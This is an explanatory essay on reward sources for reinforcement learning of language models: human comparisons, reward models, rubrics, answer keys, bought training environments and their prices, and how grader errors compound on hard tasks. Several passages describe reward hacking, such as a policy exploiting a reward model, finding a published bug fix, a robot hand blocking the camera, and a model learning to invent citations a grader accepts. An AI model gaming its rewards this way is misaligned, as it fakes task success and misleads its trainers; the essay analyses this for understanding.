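# Dependence on human and stronger-model rewards in reinforcement learning on hard tasks

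## Where does the reward come from when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system makes an attempt, something scores it, and the training procedure changes the system so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use it as a late stage of training. The model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of web pages and books. It then usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate worked examples. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt but no example to imitate.

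For most language models, the reward has come from people, from things people wrote (answer keys, software tests, marking schemes), or from a stronger model that had learned from human judgement. This works well on tasks that people can mark easily. Whether it still works as tasks get harder depends a lot on the kind of reward.

### The training loop

The model being trained, called the *policy*, attempts a task several times, such as a competition algebra problem whose answer is 12. The attempts differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. A complete attempt, including the reasoning and any actions such as running a program, is a *rollout*. A *grader* gives each rollout a number, the *reward*. The grader may be a person, a model, or a short program that compares the last line with 12. An optimisation algorithm then slightly adjusts the policy's parameters to make rollouts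 with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less probable, and the process repeats with another task. Together, the task, the grader and the software in which the policy acts form an *environment*.

A raw reward means little until there is something to compare it with. Proximal policy optimisation, the older standard algorithm, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper comparison: score a group of rollouts on the same task and measure each one against the group's average. This is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. If *G* rollouts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of rollout *i* is

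$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy makes 8 attempts at the algebra problem and 2 of them end in 12. The grader gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. Every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct rollouts and lowers it for those in the other six, in proportion to their advantages. To keep the step small, a clip removes the incentive to move any token's probability too far in one update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the policy.

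Advantages depend only on how the rewards within a group compare, so rewards of 10 and 0 would give exactly the same advantages as 1 and 0. A correct rollout gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts in its group are correct. If only one in eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65. If none were correct, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the group. This is why the recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout.

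This training takes a great many rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental reasoning model, R1-Zero, whose score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek trained it for 10,400 steps, with 16 rollouts on each of 32 questions at every step, which comes to about 5.3 million rewards. A person marking one rollout a minute would have needed more than forty working years, and late in training a single rollout could run to 65,536 tokens. So a machine assigns nearly all the rewards, and people contribute indirectly, through whatever the machine uses to score the rollouts.

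### Comparisons that become a reward model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games. The systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to score directly, so the researchers trained a second network to predict which behaviour people would prefer and used its predictions as rewards. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. Most tasks needed at most a few hours of this work, and the contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. About an hour of feedback was enough for a simulated robot to learn a backflip, a movement that seems hard to score with a formula.

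A network of this kind is a *reward model*. It turns comparisons into numbers with the help of an assumption that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model, after a paper of 1952: every item has a hidden score, and the gap between two scores fixes the odds that a person prefers one item to the other. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win. For a prompt *x*, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the predicted probability of the human choice and the resulting loss are

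$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the reward model scores the preferred response one point higher, it predicts the human choice with probability 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it has the order backwards by one point, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all the comparisons.

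Adding five points to every score would leave the gaps between scores unchanged, and so the loss too. The scores are only relative, and no particular score separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, that the data is relative too, since the chosen answer is often just the better of those on offer, and sometimes all of them are wrong.

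OpenAI applied the method to a general-purpose assistant, InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A single ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Rankings on 33,000 prompts were used to train the reward model, and the policy was then trained on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. A penalty for straying from the fine-tuned starting model was meant to limit over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues call quite high and which is close to the agreement among researchers in earlier work on summaries. Even so, two trained people disagreed on more than a quarter of the comparisons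 the reward model had to learn from.

Lambert argues that people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, which is the case for asking people to compare answers instead of writing them. Researchers call this difference the *generation-verification gap*, and much of the optimism about reinforcement learning depends on the gap being wide. A second assumption, which is older and gets less attention, is that preferences can be measured on a scale. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace it from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through Bentham and Ramsey in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. They point out that reinforcement learning took its mathematics from control engineering. Success in that field has a definite meaning, such as using the least energy, but there is no such definition of a good essay.

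Models have since taken over part of the comparing, a practice known as *model feedback*. For general requests such as creative writing and role-play, DeepSeek trained R1's reward model on 66,000 comparisons judged by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. V3 judged each pair four times with the order of the responses shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear gap between the averaged scores. Human judgment still enters indirectly, through V3's own supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and through the judging instructions, which define what counts as helpful, relevant and concise. *DeepSeek-R1* also acknowledges that the base model may have picked up knowledge indirectly from OpenAI's models during pretraining, because some of the web pages in its data contained many of their answers.

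Other teams openly train their graders on the judgements of stronger models. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) observes that mid-sized models often struggle with complex marking instructions. It therefore has several frontier models mark the same responses, takes the median mark on each criterion, and trains the smaller grader to reproduce it. The median removes mistakes made by any one frontier model, but not errors that most of them share. The leading developers have not disclosed how much they rely on such judgements, and Lambert describes the balance between human and model preferences in the latest models as unknown.

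### Marking schemes, answer keys and proofs

A reward model buries its criteria in its parameters. A *rubric* writes them down, as a list with weights, and a language model marks the rollout on each item. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents to write research reports. A model marks each report from 0 to 4 on several criteria, each with its own weight. The marks are rescaled to between 0 and 1, and their weighted average is the reward. For example, a report that gets 4 on a criterion of weight 3, 2 on one of weight 2 and 0 on one of weight 1 would earn (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0)/6, or about 0.67.

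Someone had to choose the criteria behind that 0.67, and a judge had to apply each one. Models can now draft the criteria too, but they work from human material. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that derives rubrics from expert answers or strong references, another that derives them by contrasting preferred responses with rejected ones, and a medical system that takes its standards from patient records and conversations. Applying the criteria is less reliable than writing them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) says that rubrics extend reinforcement learning beyond tasks with checkable answers, but make it depend strongly on the quality of whatever applies them.

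DeepSeek-R1 made a different approach famous, the *verifiable reward*, which a program computes, for example by comparing a final answer with a key. DeepSeek did not use trained reward models on reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. It trained its policy on about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. On a mathematics question, the policy received an accuracy reward of 1 if its answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise, and a separate reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.

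DeepSeek presents the result as freedom from human-labelled reasoning, which is fair, since R1-Zero was not fine-tuned on worked solutions before its reinforcement learning began. But its rewards still depended on human work. The mathematics questions came from exams and competitions, and each had a reference answer. The bug-fixing tasks came from real issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and included unit tests. For 7,655 problems from the programming-contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder, the official tests were not public, so DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generated candidate tests. DeepSeek then discarded the tests on which known-correct submissions produced wrong outputs, and from the rest selected those that caught known-incorrect submissions. The submissions used to choose the tests were presumably written by human contestants.

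Matching against a key also works only for some tasks. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that such rules usually require the answer in a fixed format and are hard to design when a correct answer, such as a proof, can take many forms. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training data for this reason. If the policy instead writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program called the kernel checks it and accepts or rejects it. Yang and colleagues rank this among the strongest signals available, but add that acceptance does not show that the formal statement captures the intended theorem, and that a check that times out refutes nothing. A mathematician, or a model that learned from mathematicians' texts, still has to write the formal statement.

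Developers now combine all of these. The general training stage in *GLM-5* (2026) uses fixed rules and two kinds of learned reward model. It also includes responses written by human experts as a reference for style, because optimising on model-generated text alone tends to produce verbose, formulaic prose.

### Rewards from the policy itself

A *self-generated reward* is computed from the policy's own outputs, without an outside grader. In the simplest version, the policy answers a question many times and the most common answer is treated as correct. If five of eight rollouts on an algebra problem end in 12 and three end in 15, the five earn a reward of 1 and the three earn 0. Other versions reward confidence, measured by how much of the policy's predicted probability falls on a few next words.

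This method is attractive because nobody has to know the answer. But if five rollouts had ended in 15, those five would have earned the reward, whether or not 15 was correct. According to Yang and colleagues, confidence is informative only if the model already gives good solutions a useful share of its probability and is generally more confident when it is right. Both conditions depend on what the model learned earlier, mostly from text that people wrote. The method therefore still relies on human input, but that input comes from pretraining, and reinforcement learning adds no more.

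### What each new task needs

People contribute to a reward by making a new judgement for each task or by setting a criterion that applies to many tasks. Most reward sources involve some of both.

| Reward source | Needed for each new task | Reusable across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct human judgement | A person's verdict on the rollouts | Instructions to the judges |
| Reward model | Nothing | A network fitted to past human or model comparisons |
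| Rubric with a model as grader | Often a fresh list of criteria | The grader, with its own training on human judgement |
| Answer key | A correct answer | The matching program |
| Software tests | A test suite | The software that runs it |
| Proof checker | A formal statement of the theorem | The rules of the logic |
| Majority vote or confidence | Nothing beyond the question | What the policy learned in pretraining |

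Answer keys make scoring automatic, but like direct human judgement, they require new supervision each time. Yang and colleagues write that "automatic scoring alone does not remove per-instance supervision". One key can score 16 rollouts or 16,000, but only on its own question. A reward model, by contrast, will score any response to any prompt, including prompts unlike any its human judges saw.

The entry "Nothing" in the reward model's row is slightly too favorable, because reward models become outdated. Lambert reports that comparisons work best when the responses come from the model in training or a close relative, and every round of training changes that model. *DeepSeekMath* tried to address this by continually retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, with 10% of older data mixed in.

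### A ladder of receding supervision

Yang and colleagues arrange these arrangements, and some more ambitious ones, on a ladder of five levels:

- L0, per-instance human supervision: each training task comes with an answer, preference or judgement from a person.
- L1, human-grounded evaluation: a reward model, rubric or language-model judge applies human criteria to many rollouts.
- L2, reward beyond human evaluation: the reward comes mainly from the policy's confidence, agreement among its samples, available references or observable outcomes in an environment, while people still provide most of the tasks.
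- L3, experience beyond human design: the training process also generates or selects its own tasks and environments, within goals and limits that people set.
- L4, autonomous co-evolution: policy, rewards and tasks develop together in a lasting loop, and people contribute intentions, safety constraints and independent oversight.

The ladder sorts sources of supervision by who has to keep supplying what while training runs, so one training pipeline can occupy several rungs. In standard training on human preferences, the comparisons belong to L0 and the reward model that learns from them belongs to L1. A higher rung does not mean that the model is more capable, more reliable or better aligned, or that less human knowledge went into the system over its history.

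For reasoning tasks, the lower levels are hard to tell apart. Yang and colleagues put task-specific answers and test suites at L0, but also list stored references and the results of running code among the sources at L2. They concede that the boundaries are not always sharp, and it is probably sensible to place a given system by how much new human material its next thousand tasks would require. A bigger problem for studying dependence is that the levels don't separate stronger models from other model judges. A judge far more capable than the policy and a judge no better than the policy both count as L1. A developer who replaces contractors with a frontier model's verdicts therefore moves from L0 to L1, but may only have replaced dependence on people with dependence on a stronger model.

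### Three meanings of "hard"

People say that reinforcement learning struggles on hard tasks and mean quite different things by it.

A task can be hard because it is *slow to grade*. The grader reaches the right verdict, but only after an afternoon of an expert's work or hours of computing. DeepSeek said it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering with R1 because evaluation was slow, even though the tests were automatic.

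Graders can also return verdicts quickly and cheaply but *get them wrong* too often. In the group of eight, suppose the grader passes one of the six wrong rollouts by mistake, a *false positive*. Three rollouts now have a reward of 1, and each gets an advantage of about +1.29. The update pushes the wrong one up as hard as the two right ones, because the formula depends only on the reward, not on whether the answer is correct. DeepSeek limited its exposure to such errors by using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, since using them for more steps risked teaching the policy to exploit the reward model.

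In the remaining sense of "hard", the policy almost never solves the task. Its *success rate*, the share of its rollouts that are correct, is close to zero, so in most groups all eight rollouts receive a reward of zero and therefore an advantage of zero. This can happen even when the grader is perfect and free.

A task can have some of these difficulties without the others, although they often occur together and people therefore conflate them. If someone has stated an open conjecture correctly in Lean, attempted proofs take little effort to grade and are nearly impossible to grade wrongly, but a policy may make a million attempts without earning a reward. A policy can finish a novel on every attempt, but a reader needs days to grade each one, and two readers may well disagree about whether it is any good.

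## What does it cost to have people write rewards for hard tasks?

Companies that train language models still pay people to judge single answers, but they now also pay for tasks and graders that can keep judging answers without people, and these take much longer to make. In 2017 a contractor could compare two clips of a simulated robot in three to five seconds. In 2026 an engineer can take a whole day to design a top-grade programming task for training a model, the journalist 许 reports in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, an account of a discussion among analysts at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the AI industry.

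### What the developers buy

Purchases include comparisons, answers written by experts, rubrics, test suites and complete environments. Barber and Denain, who surveyed the trade for the research institute Epoch AI, give an imitation of Excel as an example of an environment. In one task, the model might have to turn a table of raw data into a pivot table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. The imitation can be used for hundreds of tasks, but someone has to write each task and its solution. In programming, an environment more often holds a single task, because setting up a copy of a code repository costs little.

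Software engineers build the environment, and people from the relevant profession decide what the policy should do in it. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that doctors, lawyers and finance professionals design tasks, write the expected solutions and specify what earns a reward, either in a rubric or in a strict program. Some also grade the policy's attempts. Their contracts typically last at least three months. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, gives an idea of how experienced these people are. It has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, and many of the tasks take a person several hours. The experts who helped write them had 14 years of experience on average.

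Mercor, Handshake and Surge recruit such experts for the developers. Most firms of this kind began by matching people with jobs or interviewing candidates. More than 35 other companies sell environments, and nearly all are start-ups with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers.

### Prices

Barber and Denain consulted 18 people at environment start-ups, newer AI companies and leading developers, half in calls and half in writing. Several said a single task costs roughly $200 to $2,000. For comparison, 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an account of the data trade from November, gives Chinese prices for records of what people did while using an application, which are a simpler product.

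| Purchase | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Record of a user's actions in an app | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) | 虎嗅网 |
| Workplace record showing every step | About 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) | 虎嗅网 |
| One task with its grader | Mostly $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One top-grade programming task, July 2026 | Over $10,000 | 许 |
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
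| High-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |

The replicas look less expensive when their cost is spread over their tasks. A $300,000 replica with 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each task, and a $20,000 website replica with 200 tasks adds $100. Developers buy a website replica once and reuse it for later models. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these replicas, which at $20,000 each would cost between $2 million and $20 million.

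Prices rise with the expertise and realism that a task requires. Mathematics tasks are relatively easy to produce because they need a checkable answer but no elaborate software. The rare $20,000 price is for especially complex software engineering tasks. Two founders independently said that buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use of a task. A $400 task would then cost $1,600 to $2,000, so part of the spread in quoted prices may reflect exclusivity rather than difficulty.

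The task author's time probably accounts for only a small part of the highest prices. At $100 an hour, an engineer's day costs $800. If a task takes a day to design and sells for $10,000, the rest of the price must cover failed drafts, checks and the supplier's margin, and reflect the scarcity of people who can design such tasks well.

### Quality control

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said the most important mark of quality was robustness against *reward hacking*. A policy hacks a reward when it earns a high score without doing the task. In a bug-fixing task, for example, it may find the published fix on the web or open a later version of the code that contains it. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader for such hacks. The money spent on this checking goes toward reducing false positives.

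Suppliers also have to get the difficulty right. Several interviewees wanted the policy to succeed in at least 2 or 3% of its rollouts, or at least once in 64 or 128. If it never succeeds, the task may be too hard for now, or it may be impossible because its author made a mistake. A supplier can find out which by paying a second expert to solve the task without seeing the answer.

One founder said that finding experts isn't that hard, but "managing them and doing quality control is hard". A researcher at a newer AI company had trouble finding people to oversee the work. Someone has to keep the contractors motivated, check that they are who they claim to be, and make sure they aren't using a language model to do the work, because the developer would then be paying expert rates for model feedback.

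Sellers benefit from describing quality as rare, but buyers seem to have the same complaint. 虎嗅网 reports that developers now calculate the return on the data they buy, test what it contributes, and blacklist suppliers whose data is a mess. Even well-known tasks can be bad. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of bug-fixing tasks for testing models, and a check of 138 of its tasks found substantial problems in 59.4%. Researchers had used those tasks in public for a long time, whereas far fewer people ever look at the tasks a developer buys privately.

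### How much the developers spend

The most quoted figure comes from September 2025, when the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments during the following year. Actual spending may have been higher or lower. ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* that $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each (about what a decent software engineer costs per hour) or 100,000 at $10,000 each.

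By July 2026, SemiAnalysis expected the leading developers' combined budgets for environment data that year to be well over $10 billion. Suppliers' revenues are a firmer but narrower measure. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products.

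Gross revenue includes the contractors' pay. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that Mercor's earlier figures reportedly counted everything customers paid for training data, although a significant share went to the experts. According to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, that share is about two-thirds, so contractors would have received around $410 million of the $614 million. The gross figure overstates the size of Mercor's business, but it is the right measure of what developers pay for human work.

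Annualised revenue is even easier to misread, because it multiplies a recent month by twelve. Mercor's annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June 2026, which means it made about $167 million that month, compared with a monthly average of about $102 million over the half-year. The company expected $2.8 billion by the end of the year. Handshake, a former job site for college graduates, had nearly $1 billion in gross annualised revenue from AI training when The Information reported on it in 2026, up from $550 million in January.

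Mercor and Handshake together had annualised revenue of about $3 billion, far below SemiAnalysis's $10 billion. Surge, the environment start-ups and the developers' own teams account for some of the difference, but SemiAnalysis's figure is also an estimate of budgets, which companies may not spend in full. Not all of the $3 billion pays for rewards, because the same experts also write tests that measure finished models. Figures for China are even less precise. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, with no separate figure for environments.

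Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* on November 10 that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. He put its network at more than five million experts. If they had shared the contractors' $410 million equally, each would have earned about $80 in six months, so most of them presumably did little or no paid work. Mercor had also bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in.

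Some developers are hiring experts directly. This saves the supplier's margin, which at Mercor was 33% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but the developer then has to do the recruiting and checking itself. Hiring directly also keeps training priorities secret. Kourabi and Patel report that several developers mostly stopped buying from Scale AI, once one of their largest suppliers, after their competitor Meta acquired a large stake in it. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026.

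These costs are small compared with the cost of *compute*, the computing power used to train and run models. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. At that rate, $1 billion a year for environments would equal about 2.5% of the compute bill. In 2025, ryan_greenblatt guessed that Anthropic was spending around $6 billion a year in total, and $1 billion would have been about a sixth of that.

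### Should a task cost as much as the compute spent on it?

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argued that developers were about to pay much more for each task, and would be right to. They have an interest in the matter: their company, Mechanize, sells environments. Their estimate of the compute that a single task consumes is

$$500{,}000 \text{ tokens} \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}} \times 64 \text{ rollouts} \times 5 \text{ uses} = \$2{,}400$$

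Erdil and colleagues base their compute estimate on the $15 that customers paid for a million tokens of output from xAI's Grok 4. They treat this price as the true cost of the compute because xAI could have sold the same capacity to customers. At 500,000 tokens per rollout, one rollout costs $7.50 and a group of 64 costs $480. Developers use a task in several research and production runs, and five uses bring the total to 320 rollouts, or $2,400. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast for the following year. In August 2025, they put the average at around 100,000, which brings the cost of 320 rollouts down to $480 per task.

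Erdil and colleagues argue that compute and tasks are complements, so a shortage of either wastes much of what a developer spends on the other. If a developer buys a task for $100 and spends $2,400 on compute for it, the total is $2,500. A $1,000 task would raise the total by 36%, to $3,400. The extra $900 is well spent if the policy learns at least 36% more from the better task. On this reasoning, they predicted that within about a year developers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models.

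The result depends heavily on the inputs. Erdil and colleagues take the group size of 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reports 16 rollouts per question for R1-Zero, and with 16 the total drops to $600. ryan_greenblatt agreed with the direction of the argument but thought it overstated spending on the average environment by perhaps ten times or more. ryan_greenblatt estimated that a long rollout costs between $0.10 and $1, and that a hard programming task might need 100 to 1,000 of them, or $10 to $1,000 of compute. A company can easily charge customers three times what the compute costs it, and many training tasks are small and need little reasoning.

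If compute costs only $100 per task, the case for expensive tasks is far weaker. Replacing a $100 task with a $1,000 one would raise the total cost from $200 to $1,100, so the policy would have to learn 5.5 times as much to justify the price. A commenter objected that rollouts on hard programming tasks often use millions of tokens. ryan_greenblatt accepted that the gap between the two estimates is much smaller for the hardest tasks, and found it more plausible that companies would pay such sums for some excellent environments than for typical ones.

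Prices since then fit that narrower prediction best. Barber and Denain's interviewees reported prices of $200 to $2,000, mostly below "a few thousand dollars", while the best programming tasks were selling for over $10,000 by July 2026. The prediction about typical tasks is hard to check because developers don't publish the average price they pay.

### What money does not buy quickly

A developer convinced by Mechanize's argument still could not simply multiply its budget by ten. ryan_greenblatt expected companies to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on reinforcement learning compute, because they already have an industrial process for buying more compute and cannot expand environment production as fast. One founder told Barber and Denain that only the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality limited the company's revenue.

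Several interviewees valued knowledge of the field, skill in prompting models and a sense of how people use the product above training in machine learning, so the people in short supply are not necessarily those with the best degrees. One thought that a very heavy user of a coding assistant might be better than an AI researcher at working out what current models can do. That knowledge comes from long practice with recent models and presumably becomes outdated when new ones appear. Erdil and colleagues think the best tasks will come from full-time specialists who spend months getting to know their material. A bigger budget can pay for more specialists but can't shorten the time each one needs.

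Feedback is also slow. A supplier may discover a flaw in a grader only when a policy exploits it, and a buyer learns how useful a batch of tasks is by training on it. Every repair then needs another test. Hiring more authors increases the number of tasks but doesn't speed up each round of testing and repair.

Tasks also become less useful as the policy improves. One interviewee suggested replacing a task with a harder one once the policy solves it about 70% of the time. With groups of eight rollouts, the policy can still learn from a task at that success rate, because about 94% of groups contain both right and wrong answers. At 95%, about two-thirds of groups are entirely correct and contribute nothing to training. The same interviewee would buy some tasks that the policy does not yet solve, some that it solves 5% of the time and some that it solves 30% of the time, so that the hardest become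 useful as training proceeds.

An imitation of Excel may stay useful for several generations of models, but developers have to replace the tasks inside it with harder ones as models improve. They can try to get more from each expert judgement, or have software build the tasks. As long as people write the tasks, each new one needs an author who can still solve problems that the model being trained mostly fails.

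## What happens when people can no longer judge the work reliably?

Even a grader who can solve a problem will sometimes mark an attempt wrongly. The same small error rate does little harm on tasks the policy often solves but a great deal of harm on tasks it rarely solves.

### One grader, three success rates

Suppose a grader passes 5% of wrong rollouts and fails 5% of correct ones. Call the policy's success rate *p*, the false positive rate *α* and the rate of missed successes *β*. Out of all rollouts, a share $p(1-\beta)$ are correct and earn the reward, while a share $(1-p)\alpha$ are wrong and earn it too. The share of rewarded rollouts that are correct is therefore

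$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha}$$

At a success rate of 30%, this comes to 0.285/(0.285 + 0.035), or 89%. The same calculation for 100,000 rollouts gives:

| Success rate | Correct rollouts rewarded | Wrong rollouts rewarded | Correct share of rewarded rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28,500 | 3,500 | 89% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

The same arithmetic applies to screening for a rare disease, where most positive results come from healthy people because they far outnumber the sick.

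With these error rates, correct and incorrect rollouts earn the same number of rewards when the success rate is 5%. To keep 89% of rewards going to correct rollouts at a 1% success rate, the grader could pass only about one in 850 incorrect rollouts. At 0.1%, it could pass only one in 8,600. A grader's false positive rate has to fall roughly in proportion to the success rate, and a tired contractor seems unlikely to manage that.

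### Random errors and consistent ones

A low share of correct rollouts among the rewarded ones doesn't necessarily ruin training. Suppose the grader's errors are independent, meaning that the chance of a slip depends only on whether the rollout is correct. A correct rollout then earns 1 − *β* on average and a wrong one earns *α*. If *r*(*y*) is the true reward of rollout *y*, 1 or 0, the average reward it gets is

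$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r(y)] = \alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,r(y)$$

The constant *α* goes to every rollout alike, so it disappears when the algorithm compares each rollout with the others. The true reward remains, multiplied by 1 − *α* − *β*. With two error rates of 5% that factor is 0.9, so the average learning signal points in the right direction and is 10% weaker, whether the success rate is 30% or 0.1%. (GRPO then rescales each group's rewards, which changes the size of the step.)

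But any real update uses a limited number of rollouts. At a success rate of 0.1%, the 4,995 wrongly rewarded rollouts each push the policy in some unrelated direction, and the pushes cancel only over a very large sample. If right and wrong rollouts produce updates of similar size, the number of rollouts needed to match a perfect grader's ratio of signal to noise grows by the factor

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{(1-\alpha-\beta)^2\,p(1-p)}$$

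where *q* is the share of all rollouts that earn a reward. This is about 1.3 at a success rate of 30%, 7 at 1% and 60 at 0.1%. Independent errors mostly cost compute. Only when *α* and *β* add up to 1 does the signal vanish, because the grader then passes wrong rollouts as often as right ones.

A real grader's mistakes often have a common cause, though. Suppose all the false positives come from one kind of wrong rollout, which cites an invented but plausible source, and the grader always passes it. At a success rate of 1%, such rollouts are about five times as common as correct ones. They also get slightly more reward on average, because the grader sometimes fails a correct answer. Training can then raise the average reward almost to 1 by teaching the model to invent a citation every time. More rollouts don't help, because averaging over them reduces the noise but still favors invented citations.

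*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which people judged from flat images whether a robotic hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of towards the object, and the two looked the same on screen. A second annotator looking at the same image would have made the same mistake.

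### Errors in what experts write

Measuring how often experts are wrong is hard because it requires better experts. The best public evidence comes from benchmarks, the sets of tasks researchers use to compare models, because outsiders can check them. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Each question is short-answer or multiple-choice and has an answer key.

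To check the benchmark presented in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) recruited students from top American universities to solve 200 of its questions in full. They then removed or repaired the kinds of question that caused problems and repeated the exercise on another 200. They estimate that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions. On a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count as disagreement. Some dissenters were mistaken. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that settled the question.

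Outsiders found more errors in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, concluded that published research contradicts the answers to about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

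In a larger audit from Alibaba, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside specialists review all 2,500 questions, compared the answer keys with repeated attempts by several models, and left the final decision to their own experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle 689. One faulty question was about how often a model accepts its own draft when it does both the drafting and the checking. In theory, the rate is exactly 1, but the key's answer was less than 1 because the chip uses different routines for the two steps, which give slightly different numbers.

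Some repairs changed only the explanation that accompanies the answer, which is not used in scoring, and many of the unsettled questions were outside the auditors' expertise, so the audit does not show that three-quarters of the keys were bad. Even so, the repairs raised most models' scores on the whole exam by 7 to 10 percentage points. On questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. A little of that gain may come from keys being changed towards the answers of the models that took part in the audit.

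The way the exam's makers chose questions probably contributed to the errors. They offered prizes of up to $5,000 and accepted a short-answer question only if every model they tried got it wrong. A question with a wrong answer key will almost always pass that filter. The makers logged over 70,000 attempted submissions, and about 13,000 questions that the models failed went on to human reviewers. If 5% of the 70,000 had wrong keys, for example, and all of those passed the filter, they would have made up 27% of the 13,000. A developer who selects training tasks that the current policy fails applies much the same filter.

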